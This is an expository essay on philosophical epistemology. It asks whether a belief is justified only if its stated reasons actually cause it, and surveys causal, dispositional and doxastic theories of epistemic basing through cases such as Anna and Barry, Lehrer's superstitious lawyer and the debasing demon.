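# Does a belief's justification depend on its stated reasons actually causing it?

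## Having a reason, believing for a reason and giving a reason

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, usually distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief for those reasons. A person can have excellent evidence for a claim but believe it because of something else, such as a hope or a grudge. When asked why they believe it, they may sincerely cite the evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the belief less justified. The answer bears on whether people should check their beliefs by looking inward for what caused them or by arguing about the reasons with others.

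In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ru Ye illustrates the distinction with two students in the same course, Anna and Barry. Both have done exceptionally well in their papers and exams, so both have strong evidence that they will get an A. Both believe that they will, Anna because of this evidence and Barry because he hopes so. Ye writes that Anna's belief is intuitively the better of the two, even though her evidence is no better than Barry's.

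The usual explanation is that Barry has one kind of justification and lacks another. Silva and Oliveira set out the common definitions in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*. A person has propositional justification for a claim if she has good enough reasons to believe it, even if she believes it for other reasons or doesn't believe it at all. For example, someone may know that Simon said he would be home and that he is reliable, without forming the belief that he is probably home.

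Doxastic justification is believing something in a justified way. On Silva and Oliveira's definition this takes propositional justification, the belief itself, and an appropriate connection between the belief and the reasons that support it. Anna meets all these conditions. Barry has the reasons and the belief, but not the connection. (The vocabulary varies. Roderick Firth, who introduced the distinction in 1978, wrote of propositional and doxastic "warrant", and other philosophers contrast justifiable beliefs with justified ones, or justification with well-foundedness.)

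Most epistemologists use the term "basing" for the relation between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it, as opposed to reasons the person merely has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers generally think that a justified belief must be based on a reason, but that basing alone does not make a belief justified.

A belief can be unjustified even when it is based on good reasons, as in a case by John Turri that Silva and Oliveira discuss. A juror, Miss Improper, knows that the defendant had a motive, that he had threatened the victim, that several eyewitnesses place him at the scene and that his fingerprints were on the weapon. She concludes from these facts that he is guilty, but it is only because she consulted tea leaves that she thinks the facts point to his guilt. Silva and Oliveira accept that she bases her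 belief on good evidence, but deny that she believes justifiably. Because of such cases, some philosophers require "proper" basing, though they disagree about what makes it proper.

The philosopher William Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, accepted both having adequate grounds and believing on adequate grounds as legitimate concepts of justification, but he thought the second was more informative about how good a belief is. His example was a man who has excellent reasons to suppose that someone is trying to discredit him professionally, but who believes it out of paranoia and would have believed it just as firmly without those reasons. Alston argued that this is a bad way to form a belief for anyone who aims at truth. Having adequate grounds puts a person in a position to believe justifiably, whether or not they actually base the belief on those grounds.

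### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

Part of the difficulty is that "reason" has two meanings. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why someone holds a belief, and a justifying reason is a consideration that supports the belief's truth. Gascón (2020), in *Putting Reasons in their Place*, takes this distinction from philosophers of action, who use it to separate why someone did something from what made the action right. Anna's marks are both kinds of reason for her belief. Barry has a justifying reason in his marks, but he holds his belief only because of his hope, which doesn't support it.

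Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, draws a similar parallel with action, using an observation Donald Davidson made in 1963. A coach has two reasons to put his daughter in the game: it is her turn, and he would like her to score the winning goal. He has both reasons, but because he never shows favouritism on the field, only the first is the reason why he puts her in.

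Something can explain why a person holds a belief without being the reason for which they hold it. In Sylvan's survey *Epistemic Reasons II*, Jessie has a brain lesion that makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has these beliefs, but she has no reasons of her own for them. Bobby believes he will be reunited with an old friend because he read it in a fortune cookie, which is a poor reason but still his own. Basing concerns reasons like Bobby's, so a theory of basing has to do more than list the causes of a belief.

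A stated reason is one that a person or an AI model offers for a belief or an answer. It may justify the belief, explain it, do both or do neither. If a friend asks Barry why he expects an A, he will probably mention his marks. His marks are a good reason to expect an A, but he is mistaken if he means that they explain how he came to expect it.

Barry may be confabulating rather than lying. To confabulate is to sincerely give a false account of why one thinks or acts as one does. Gascón cites an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Most people chose the pair furthest to the right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that position had influenced their choice.

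People rationalize when they look for reasons to support a conclusion they already favour, and their search is biased by something that is not evidence for the conclusion and that they don't mention. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) give the example of Dana, who gets a $20 bill in her change from a newspaper seller instead of a $1 bill. She wants to keep it and quickly finds reasons to: the seller is a fool, last week's papers were wet, and everyone else would do the same. If she had seen another customer keep the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

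Confabulation is a mistake about causes, whereas a rationalizer may offer only arguments and say nothing about causes. Dana could argue that she is allowed to keep the money without making any claim about what led her to that conclusion.

Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is not always a fault. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine reading a study by an ice cream manufacturers' group which found that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to life. A reader who goes through the study looking for the flaw she expects is reasoning towards a conclusion she already favours, but she is not rationalizing, because she has good grounds for favouring it.

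### Being justified and justifying

Alston also insisted on distinguishing being justified in a belief from justifying it. Being justified is a state a person is in, while justifying a belief is doing something to show that it is true or that one is justified in holding it. Someone who sees milk on the table is justified in believing that there is milk there, even if she has done nothing to show it.

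Alston also rejected a weaker link between being justified and justifying, on which a person's belief is justified only if she can justify it. He thought most people cannot justify the beliefs they base on perception or introspection, so the requirement would leave them with far fewer justified beliefs than we suppose they have.

Giving a reason for a belief is different from believing it for that reason. If Alston is right, Anna may be justified in expecting an A even if she has never told anyone why, while Barry may defend the same expectation perfectly and still not be justified in the way she is.

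Reliabilism goes further in separating justification from giving reasons. On this view, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. For example, if ordinary eyesight generally gives people true beliefs about nearby objects, my belief that there is a tree in front of me is justified, even if I can say nothing in its defence. Alston thought that reliability mattered but was not enough for justification. He imagined someone whose beliefs about tomorrow's weather seem to come from nowhere, although an unknown mechanism reliably produces them. He argued that these beliefs would be reliable but not justified in his sense, because the person would have no grounds for them.

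### Three questions about a stated reason

When someone offers a reason that did not produce the belief, it is possible to ask:

- Does the evidence support the claim?
- Does this person hold the belief in a justified way?
- Can others correct the person if the belief is wrong?

Discussions of whether justification "depends on" the real causes of a belief can easily run these together. In Barry's case they have different answers.

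Whether the evidence supports the claim that Barry will get an A depends on his marks and how the teacher grades the course, not on his psychology. A classmate who only wants to know whether he will get an A can check the reason he gives and rely on it, even if it never influenced him.

It is harder to say whether Barry holds the belief in a justified way, and much of the philosophical dispute is about this. If good reasons justify a belief only if they cause it, his marks do not justify his holding it. If he only needs to accept the marks as a good reason, or be able to defend the belief by citing them, he may be as justified as Anna.

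Even on a causal view, a belief can be justified when its stated reason did not cause it, because it may rest on something else that is a good ground. Alston pointed out that people often come to believe that someone is angry from the way he looks and acts, without any conscious inference. Suppose a woman correctly reads her brother's anger from his face, then tells a friend she knew from a curt remark, which in fact made no impression on her. She is wrong about her reason, but her belief still rests on what she saw, and a causal theorist or a reliabilist could count it as justified. On a causal view, the problem with Barry's belief is what actually produced it.

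Anna and Barry may also respond differently to correction. Suppose the university finds an error, and both students' real marks are much lower. Anna will presumably stop expecting an A. Barry may concede the point about his marks but go on expecting an A, and next mention how well he gets on with the teacher. His friend has refuted the reason he gave, but he still has the hope that sustains his belief.

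Barry's belief may have started from hope but come to depend on his marks after months of citing them, in which case the bad news would change his mind. His marks would then be a sustaining cause, something that keeps a belief in place now, whether or not it first produced the belief. Alston meant "based on" to cover both what first gave rise to a belief and what sustains it later, so a belief's history does not settle what it is based on today.

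A justified belief can also be hard to correct. If the friend explains that the brother's curt remark was a joke, the woman will still think he is angry, and the friend won't know that they should be discussing his face. Miss Improper is in nearly the opposite position. She was not justified in thinking that the evidence pointed to guilt, but she did rely on that evidence. If the fingerprints turned out to belong to someone else, she might well change her mind.

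### The main views

Moore describes the causal view, on which good reasons justify a belief only if they cause it in the right way, as the dominant one. Sylvan reports that its most popular version requires reasons to causally sustain the belief. Marshall Swain loosened the causal requirement by also allowing a belief to be based on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. Keith Lehrer and Joseph Tolliver held instead that a person bases a belief on a reason by believing that it is a good reason for the belief. Ye combines the two approaches by requiring that the reason cause the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it.

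Other philosophers start from what people do with reasons in conversation. Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, rejects Alston's separation and argues that to be justified is ordinarily to be able to defend one's belief when asked. Gascón holds that reasons are grounds for use in argument with others and need not cause anyone's belief. He is replying to Hilary Kornblith, a reliabilist who doubts that epistemology should take the notion of reasons for belief seriously, because people are bad at identifying what caused their beliefs. Schwitzgebel and Ellis think rationalization is harmful partly because it obstructs criticism, both of one's own reasoning and between people trying in good faith to settle a question.

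## The view that good reasons must cause the belief

On the causal view, Barry's high marks do not justify his belief that he will get an A, because they neither produced the belief nor sustain it. The view holds that a reason justifies someone in holding a belief only if the belief is based on that reason, and that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes or sustains it. Causal theorists mostly take the first claim for granted and argue about what kind of causation basing requires.

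### Why a basis would have to be a cause

In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri describes a juror who has paid close attention at trial and has excellent reasons to think the defendant guilty. She disregards them and believes he is guilty because a coin came up heads. Her belief is true and fits the evidence, but if the coin had come up tails, she would presumably have believed the opposite on the same evidence. Cases like this are the main attraction of the causal view, because if someone's good reasons don't influence what they believe, the belief agrees with those reasons only by luck.

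Another argument starts from what it means to base a belief on a reason. If Anna's reason for believing she will get an A is that her marks are high, then her marks explain why she believes it. Ye argues that the most natural explanation of this kind is causal.

Many epistemologists treat the causal view as the default, but Turri noticed that they rarely argue for it, so he gave his own argument. It starts from the claim that reasons make a difference to beliefs. Suppose you thought that an eyewitness's testimony was a juror's reason for believing the defendant guilty, and then learned that it had no effect on whether she believed this or how strongly. You would conclude that the testimony was not her reason.

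Turri also finds it obvious that something must explain why a belief is based on one reason and not another. He imagines a butcher who can judge the weight of meat by eye as reliably as a scale. The butcher sees that a slab weighs about 25 pounds, and he also sees the scale read 25, but he bases his belief on only one of these reasons. Causation would explain why the belief is based on that reason. It would also explain why reasons make a difference, since causes make a difference. For example, if an engineer tells us that a fault in a bridge made no difference to its collapse, we stop thinking that the fault caused the collapse.

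Finally, Turri argues that the rival theories cannot explain both of these things. One theory says that judging a reason good is enough for believing on the basis of it. Turri objects that people can judge two reasons good and believe for only one of them. Martin thinks that buried water on Mars and the abundance of the right conditions for life are both good evidence of life elsewhere in the universe. But months on the academic job market have exhausted him, and the evidence from Mars has no effect on what he believes. Another theory, Marshall Swain's, also counts reasons that would have caused the belief if its actual cause had been absent. Turri responds with a baseball example. Curt Schilling pitches and the Red Sox win, while Pedro Martinez, who would otherwise have pitched and won, sits in the clubhouse. Martinez makes no difference to this victory, and Turri thinks that a reason held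 in reserve likewise makes no difference to a belief.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so it is only as strong as Turri's survey of the alternatives. He concedes that someone may still devise a non-causal theory that works equally well. Some philosophers would also reject the starting point. Keith Lehrer, for example, thought that a lawyer could know from the evidence that his client was innocent, even though only his faith in tarot cards kept him believing it.

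It can also be unclear whether a cause makes a difference. If two causes are each enough to produce a belief, the belief would remain if either one were removed. Turri wants to count both as reasons, but he admits he has no clear intuitions about whether such causes make a difference.

### What produced a belief and what keeps it in place

Bondy and Carter, in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, distinguish two causal theories of basing. On a causal-history account, a belief is based on a reason that helped produce it. On a causal-sustaining account, it is based on a reason that sustains it now.

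An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how someone's reasons for a belief can change while the belief stays the same. Someone concludes that Pablo Neruda was a great poet from the premises that he was a revolutionary and that every great poet is a revolutionary. Later she realises that this inference is invalid, but she keeps the belief because she has come to think that everyone who wins the Nobel Prize in literature is a great poet, and that Neruda won it. If only the origin of a belief mattered, hers would still rest on the invalid argument. In *Epistemic Reasons II*, Sylvan rejects the original-cause theory because people can gain new bases for a belief and lose old ones.

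A causal theorist can therefore accept a reason that someone finds after reaching a conclusion, if that reason has come to help sustain the belief. If national pride has sustained the belief about Neruda all along, and the believer uses the prize only to answer doubters, then the belief is not based on the prize, however good a reason it is.

Paul Moser proposed a sustaining theory in 1989, meant only for knowledge gained by inference. On his account, a person's belief is based on a justifying reason if her accepting the reason and associating it with the belief together sustain the belief in the right way. To associate them, she must at some time have been directly aware that the reason supports the belief, though she need not have put this into words. That awareness must also leave her disposed to think of the reason if she attends to her evidence for the belief. Anna's expectation of an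 A can therefore be based on her marks even while she is thinking about something else.

Forgotten evidence is a problem for any theory that requires a sustaining cause. Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but cannot remember how they learned it. Their belief seems justified, but a reason they no longer have cannot be sustaining it.

One response is that the belief is still based on the forgotten reason because that reason originally led to it. Bondy and Carter see some merit in this, as long as the person has not since rejected the reason, because the reason may still help explain why they hold the belief. But a person could then have a justified belief without possessing any reason for it, which many would find hard to accept.

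The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the person might now have a different reason: they feel sure about tigers, and such feelings have proved reliable in the past. This helps a sustaining theory only if that thought actually sustains the belief, and few people have ever reasoned about tigers this way. On a causal view, an argument they could give but that doesn't influence them has the same status as Barry's marks.

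It seems better to say that the sense of remembering sustains the belief directly, without any argument about its reliability, just as seeing a tree sustains the belief that there is a tree. Reliabilists can instead say that the belief is justified if the whole process of learning and then remembering tends to produce true beliefs.

### Causes of the wrong kind

A reason can cause a belief without being its basis. The standard example is Alvin Plantinga's. He suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This belief rattles him, so he drops his tea and scalds his leg, and he comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped cause his belief about his leg, but he does not base the second belief on the first. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

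Turri considers two ways to limit the length of the causal chain, but both face problems. The first requires the reason to be the immediate cause of the belief. This may rule out far too much, because electrical and chemical events may always come between a sensory experience and a belief, and experiences are surely among our reasons. The second requires the reason to be the nearest mental cause. This fails in the case of Wilt, who believes that his lettuce has wilted. A random malfunction in his brain makes this belief cause another, that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. No other mental state comes between the two beliefs, but his belief about the lettuce is not his reason for the belief about the Patriots.

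Keith Korcz suggested that the causal chain must stay inside the person's cognitive system, which would exclude the spilled tea. He acknowledged that it is hard to specify which events are inside that system.

Turri points out that many other concepts have the same problem. You murder someone only if you cause their death in the right way, and you see an object only if it causes your sensations in the right way. Nobody concludes that causation is irrelevant to murder or sight. Sylvia's example shows only that causing a belief is not enough to be its basis. Barry's marks could justify his belief only if something could be the basis of a belief without causing it, and the example does not show that. Still, a theory explains very little if it doesn't specify what the right way is.

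### McCain's three conditions

Kevin McCain uses an account of causation based on interventions. An intervention is a change to one factor, made from outside, that can affect the result only through that factor. Roughly, one thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second in a regular way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out his theory, a person's belief is based on her reasons at a given time if and only if, at that time:

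1. Each of the reasons is a direct cause of the belief.
2. Each of the reasons is an actual cause of the belief.
3. If we switched off all the other direct causes and left her reasons as they are, she would still hold the belief.

A reason is a direct cause of a belief if changing the reason could change the belief while all the other relevant factors stay fixed at some setting, which need not be their real one. A reason is an actual cause if changing it in the actual circumstances could change the belief. To cover cases with more than one sufficient cause, we may first adjust the other causes, provided that the adjustment alone would not have changed the belief.

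The conditions give the right result about Sylvia. If we hold the scalded leg fixed, changing Plantinga's belief that he sees Sylvia will not change his belief that his leg hurts. The pain is therefore a direct cause of his belief that his leg hurts, but the belief about Sylvia is not.

Barry's case can be modelled with three factors: his awareness of his marks, his hope, and his belief that he will get an A. Each is either present or absent, and in fact all three are present. The implications of McCain's conditions depend on how the factors are connected.

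Suppose first that hope alone causes Barry's belief, and that his marks wouldn't lead him to it even if he had no hope. Then, with or without the hope, changing his awareness of his marks doesn't change what he believes, so his marks are neither a direct nor an actual cause. He also fails the third condition, because he would lose the belief if we removed the hope.

Now suppose that Barry's marks and his hope are each sufficient for his belief. Without the hope, he would hold the belief if he were aware of his marks and not otherwise, so the marks are a direct cause. They are also an actual cause, because removing the hope would not by itself have changed his belief, and we are allowed to remove it before testing the marks. The third condition holds because the marks are enough without the hope. A simpler test, which counted the marks as a cause only if Barry would have lacked the belief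 without them, would wrongly exclude them, since his hope would still have produced the belief.

Finally, suppose that Barry needs both the hope and his awareness of his marks to hold the belief. If he keeps the hope but loses the awareness, he stops believing, so the marks are a direct and an actual cause. But he also stops believing if we remove the hope and leave the marks, so he meets the first two conditions and fails the third.

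| What causes Barry's belief | Are his marks a direct cause? | Are they an actual cause? | Are they enough without the hope? | Is the belief based on them as justification requires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope alone | No | No | No | No |
| Marks and hope, each sufficient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marks and hope, both needed | Yes | Yes | No | No |

McCain can allow that the belief rests partly on the marks and partly on the hope when both are needed, because he leaves the third condition out of his general definition of basing. He adds that condition for the kind of basing that doxastic justification requires. Turri requires less, since he thinks a reason need only be part of the cause, though he mentions that basing might come in degrees. Degrees seem to suit this case, because Barry is responding to strong evidence, but not properly if he also needs a hope before he will accept what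 it shows.

Under McCain's conditions, only the Barry who is harder to correct has a properly based belief. If the university finds an error in his marks, the Barry who needed both the marks and the hope will stop expecting an A. The Barry for whom each was sufficient will go on expecting one out of hope, even though his belief will no longer be justified.

The model also has trouble with backup reasons. Suppose that hope alone produced Barry's belief, but his marks would have convinced him if he had not been so hopeful. If the model includes only his hope, his marks and his belief, it can't distinguish this case from the one where hope and marks are each sufficient, because the belief responds to every intervention in the same way in both cases. To distinguish them, McCain would have to add another factor, such as whether Barry ever weighed his marks.

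A drawback of requiring direct causes is that basing no longer passes along a chain of inference. Suppose Anna infers from her marks that her average is above 90, and infers from her average that she will get an A. If we hold fixed her belief about the average, changing her beliefs about individual marks will not affect her expectation of an A. On McCain's account, that expectation is therefore based on her average and not on her marks. He replies that its justification still depends on the marks, because her belief about the average must also be justified, and that belief is based on the marks.

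This reply gets the justification right, but it fits badly with how people give reasons. If a friend asks Anna why she expects an A, she may well say that her marks are high and leave out the average. We would not normally think that she was mistaken about her own reason. Ye takes the more intuitive view that someone who reaches a conclusion in two steps can base it on the reason they started from.

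### Ye's belief about support

Ye thinks the reason must cause the belief, and must do so because the person believes that the reason supports it. Plantinga's belief that he sees Sylvia leads to his belief that his leg hurts, but not because he takes her presence as evidence of pain. Ye thinks it is a mistake to look for the fault in the steps between the reason and the belief, because purely physical events in the brain are among those steps in good cases and bad ones alike.

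Ye borrows Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes to explain how one cause can enable another to have its effect. Pressing a computer's mouse key triggers the cursor's movement. The engineers' work is a structuring cause, because they built the computer so that pressing the key would move the cursor. Similarly, Anna's marks trigger her expectation of an A, and her belief that high marks point to a high grade is the structuring cause that enables them to do so.

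A simpler theory would be that the reason, together with the belief that it supports the conclusion, causes the person to believe the conclusion. Ye objects with the case of a person who thinks the room is hot and that this supports the conclusion that he is perspiring. These thoughts excite him, the excitement makes him perspire, and he then believes he is perspiring. Both thoughts helped cause the belief, but he doesn't hold it on the basis of the heat.

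Ye's own theory may not avoid this problem. We could change the case so that the thought of the heat excites him because he sees its connection to the conclusion. The heat would then lead him to the conclusion because he believes that the heat supports it, as Ye requires, but still in the wrong way.

The theory does have an advantage in explaining what makes basing proper. Miss Improper relied on good evidence but used tea leaves to judge what it showed. Ye can say that she based her belief improperly because her belief about the support was unjustified. The same idea applies to a detective who concludes from strong evidence that Jack is a murderer, then learns that his own coffee may have contained a drug that undetectably damages reasoning. The drug has nothing to do with whether Jack is guilty, so the evidence still supports the conclusion. But the detective can no longer justifiably trust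 his judgement that it does, so on Ye's account he can no longer properly base his belief on that evidence.

If the belief about support must also be justified, this could start a regress, since that belief might need its own reason and a further belief that the reason supports it. Ye answers that the regress ends with basic rules of inference, such as the rule that lets us infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q". We are justified in accepting these rules without basing them on further reasons.

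A more serious worry is that the requirement is too demanding. Young children seem to have justified beliefs about what they see, but they probably have no beliefs about evidence. Ye replies that someone can hold such a belief without stating it or consciously thinking of it, so more children may have one than we suppose. Ye doubts that a two-year-old's belief is properly based if the child has no sense of any connection between experience and the world.

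This is harder to accept for adults who have lost track of their reasons. Bondy and Carter mention the belief that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, which many people hold justifiably without being aware of any particular reason for it. People who are unaware of their reason cannot believe that it supports the date.

Ye's theory also has the surprising result that Barry would hold his belief for no reason at all. His marks would not be its basis because, although he thinks they support it, they don't cause it. His hope causes the belief and explains it, but would not be its basis either. Ye accepts that people cannot base a belief on something they consider irrelevant to its truth, and Barry presumably doesn't think that hoping for an A is evidence that he will get one.

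### Turri's cognitive traits

Turri does not require any belief about support. He starts from the difference between an outcome that manifests a disposition and one that merely happens because of it. If a glass falls and breaks, the breaking manifests its fragility. If someone catches a falling carafe because they know that glass is fragile, the carafe stays intact partly because it is fragile, but staying intact does not manifest its fragility.

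On his account, a reason is among someone's reasons for a belief if and only if it causes the belief in a way that manifests at least some of that person's cognitive traits. A cognitive trait is a habit or disposition to form or sustain beliefs and similar attitudes in certain circumstances, such as trusting what other people say. Some of these traits are bad, including fallacious patterns of reasoning, so a belief can be based on a reason without being justified by it.

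Someone in Plantinga's position does have a habit of believing that he is in pain when he is, and that habit operates at the end of the chain. Turri replies that the whole causal relation, from the person's seeing Sylvia to his believing that his leg hurts, has to manifest a trait, and the person has no habit of treating Sylvia's presence as a sign of pain. Wilt's association of lettuce with football is a random quirk, so it manifests no trait either.

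This theory explains skilled and perceptual judgement better than Ye's does. A shepherd may judge that a storm is coming because the sky looks a certain way, even if he could describe that look only by pointing at it. Children can also have habits of belief before they have any idea of evidence.

The difficulty is that a disposition can link two beliefs even when neither is the reason for the other. Ye imagines Joe, who always runs when he believes he is late for class, and always believes he is running when he is. Joe therefore has a regular disposition to believe he is running when he believes he is late, but being late is not his reason for thinking he is running. Turri could object that this disposition is not cognitive, because it works through the movement of Joe's legs. Ye replies that ordinary reasoning also works through physical events, in the brain.

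Sylvan raises a related problem in *Epistemic Reasons II*. A person may habitually move from one thought to another while believing that the two are unconnected. Barry may be like this. If he habitually believes what he hopes, then his hope causes his belief in a way that manifests one of his traits, and Turri's account implies that his hope is his reason. But Barry would deny that his hope is evidence about his grade.

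Sylvan's own proposal falls between Ye's and Turri's. On this view, a consideration is someone's reason if it explains their belief because they treat considerations of that kind as reasons. Treating something as a reason does not require the concept of a reason, just as a cat can treat a bird as prey without having the concept of prey. The proposal therefore avoids Ye's difficulty about children, and it would probably exclude Barry's hope. It relies on competence, which Sylvan does not define, just as Turri does not define manifestation.

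### The debasing demon

If the basis of a belief depends on its causes, people may be wrong about what their own beliefs are based on. In 2010 Jonathan Schaffer based a new sceptical scenario on this possibility. Descartes had imagined a demon that makes things appear other than they are. Schaffer's "debasing demon" can leave a person's beliefs true, but it makes her hold them on a bad basis while making it seem to her that she holds them on a good one. For instance, her belief that she has hands might come from a blind guess, though it seems to her that she believes it because she can see them.

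Bondy and Carter set out three assumptions behind the scenario: knowledge requires a belief that is properly based on the evidence, any belief can arise on an improper basis, and it can always seem afterwards that the basis was proper. Schaffer thinks this demon is more powerful than Descartes's. No demon can deceive someone into falsely believing that she exists, but she might still believe it only as a guess.

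The scenario does not by itself show that we lack knowledge. A sceptic would also have to argue that we cannot rule the demon out, and that we must do so to know anything.

Bondy and Carter argue that the demon is impossible on any plausible account of basing. Against the causal version, they use Turri's solution to the problem of deviant chains. If the demon makes a guess sustain someone's belief that she has hands, the guess is a deviant cause, because its influence is the demon's doing and does not manifest the believer's own cognitive traits. The belief is therefore not based on the guess, and the demon has failed to give it a bad basis. They say the same about a guess that originally produced the belief.

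This may show that the demon cannot do exactly what Schaffer describes, but a sceptic can restate the worry. Even if the belief is not based on the guess, it may have no basis at all, rather than being based on what the person sees. It would then still not be properly based, and she still could not tell. The demon could also choose a victim already prone to wishful thinking and give her something to wish for.

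Bondy and Carter also suggest, following Leite, that a person's sincere statement of her reasons may help determine what her belief is based on. This would close the gap the demon exploits between her stated reasons and the basis of her belief, but it would also mean that causes alone don't determine that basis.

Other critics grant that the demon is possible but deny that scepticism follows. Conee (2015), in *Debasing Skepticism Refuted*, argues that acknowledging the possibility gives us no greater reason to think we lack knowledge. Raleigh (2025), in *On Being Debased*, offers another way to resist the sceptic.

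Even if one of these replies succeeds, people can be wrong about their reasons without any demon. Barry may sincerely believe that his marks convinced him. On the causal view, his sincerity does not make his belief any better justified if the marks had no effect on it.

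## The view that accepting good reasons is enough

Some philosophers think that a reason can be the basis of a belief without causing it, provided the person recognises it as a good reason. If they are right, Barry's belief could be justified because he considers his marks a good reason for it, even though the marks had no effect on it. Much of the argument for this view goes back to a case that Keith Lehrer published in 1971.

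### The superstitious lawyer

A lawyer is defending a man accused of eight grisly murders. All the evidence indicates that his client committed the first seven, and everyone believes he also committed the eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards. The cards indicate that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, so he believes this. He then goes back through the evidence and finds a complicated argument that shows the client is innocent of it.

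The lawyer understands the argument and accepts what it shows. But the murders were so horrible that he, like everyone else, strongly wants to believe the police have found the killer of all eight victims. The argument alone could not overcome this desire, and he believes his client is innocent only because of his faith in the cards.

Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this becomes an objection to the causal view if a good reason justifies a belief only when the belief is based on it. The lawyer's belief must then be based on the argument, even though the argument does not cause it.

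Alvin Goldman, a leading reliabilist, denied in 1979 that the lawyer knows or even justifiably believes that his client is innocent. Lehrer's verdict seemed wrong to Goldman when he clearly imagined the cards alone determining the lawyer's belief. Unlike Lehrer, who relies on what the lawyer understands, Goldman relies on what causes the lawyer's belief.

Goldman did not argue for his verdict, but Robert Audi did. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, quotes three of Audi's points. If the cards had gone the other way, the lawyer would have believed his client guilty. He would have believed in his client's innocence even if the client had been guilty. And he would have believed other falsehoods about the crime if the cards had pointed to them, such as that the client's spouse was the murderer. Audi concluded that the lawyer avoided a false belief only by luck, which could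 not be so if good evidence justified his belief.

Korcz answers that all this depends on the cards being unreliable, which is not essential to the case. Suppose the cards are completely reliable and the lawyer knows it. Korcz thinks the argument could still make the lawyer's belief better justified than the cards alone would.

But this change seems to weaken Lehrer's case. The cards would now justify the lawyer's belief, so his being justified would no longer show that his belief is based on the argument. A causal theorist could say that the argument is a further good reason that he has but isn't using.

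Audi also objected that the lawyer is only rationalizing. Korcz replies that the lawyer need not be, since he may neither doubt the argument nor be dissatisfied with his original reason. Whether he is rationalizing would depend on how he found the argument. If his faith in the cards biased his search and he kept quiet about it, he was rationalizing, though a court could still rely on the argument.

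### Reasons that would have caused the belief

Marshall Swain wanted to agree with Lehrer about the lawyer while explaining basing in terms of causes. He held that a belief is based on a reason if the reason either causes the belief or is a "pseudo-overdeterminant" of it.

In ordinary overdetermination both causes are at work, as when Barry's marks and his hope are each enough for his belief. A pseudo-overdeterminant, by contrast, does not actually contribute. On Swain's definition, a reason is a pseudo-overdeterminant of a belief if and only if:

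1. The reason does not cause the belief.
2. If none of the belief's actual causes had occurred, but the person had still had both the reason and the belief, the reason would have caused the belief.

Swain can agree with Lehrer because his second condition holds the lawyer's belief fixed. If the lawyer had never consulted the cards, he would have gone on thinking his client guilty. But Swain asks us to imagine that the lawyer has not consulted the cards, knows the argument, and believes in his client's innocence anyway. In that situation he cannot have the strong desire to think his client guilty, because it would have prevented the belief. Without the desire, nothing stops the argument from convincing him, so Swain counts the argument as a basis for the lawyer's actual belief.

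The definition needs repair if a second bad reason would have produced the belief in the absence of the first. Jonathan Kvanvig imagined that the lawyer has also visited a fortune-teller, who would have convinced him if the cards had not. If we remove only the cards, the fortune-teller causes the belief, so the argument fails the test. Korcz thinks Swain can deal with this by removing the fortune-teller as well.

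Korcz's own counterexample is harder to avoid. A second lawyer has an argument that her client is innocent because he could not have obtained the eighth murder weapon. But her card reading convinces her that he is innocent purely because of his character, so she dismisses the argument and assumes that he somehow did get the weapon. She surely doesn't base her belief on an argument she rejects. But Swain's theory implies that she does, because without the card reading she would not have doubted the argument and it would have convinced her.

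Barry's case gives a similar result. Suppose he didn't have his hope but was still aware of his marks and still expected an A. His marks would presumably have led him to expect it. Swain would then have to say that Barry's actual belief is based on his marks, even if Barry has never considered what they show.

The best-known objection to Swain is Joseph Tolliver's. A physics student knows how to calculate a pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing back and forth once, from its length, and its length from its period. She measures a pendulum, finds that it is a metre long and calculates that its period is about two seconds. She bases her belief about the period on her belief about the length, not the other way round. Tolliver argued that if she had held both beliefs without measuring the pendulum, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's theory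 therefore implies that she bases each belief on the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Swain could reply by ruling out imagined situations that add new inferences. The student never actually inferred the length from the period, so this would rule out imagining that she did. But Swain would need to explain why we may remove a powerful desire from the lawyer's case but not add an inference to the student's.

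### Believing that a reason is good

Tolliver agreed with Lehrer about the lawyer, but he thought that the lawyer's own view of the evidence made the argument his basis. On his account, a person bases a belief on a reason at a given time if and only if:

1. She holds the belief and accepts the reason.
2. She believes that the truth of the reason is evidence for the truth of the belief.
3. If she were accepting the reason for the first time, she would become more confident that the belief is at least as likely to be true as she now takes it to be.

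The third condition is meant to give the right direction in the pendulum case. Learning the length makes the student more confident about the period, but her belief about the period doesn't make her more confident about the length, because she needed the length to calculate the period.

The lawyer may not meet this condition, though. If his faith in the cards has already made him completely certain, the argument cannot increase his confidence. Tolliver can count the argument as the basis of the lawyer's belief only if the cards left the lawyer with some doubt.

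Philosophers call a theory like Tolliver's "doxastic" because it explains basing in terms of a further belief about the reason. Such theories suit internalists, who think a belief can be justified only by something the believer can be aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Adam Leite's 2008 paper *Believing One's Reasons Are Good* as an account of this kind.

Young children seem to believe things for reasons before they have any concept of evidence. This is a problem for doxastic theories, as it was for Ye's causal theory. One reply is that a child only needs to be directly aware that one thing supports another, the sort of awareness Moser described, and need not think in terms of evidence.

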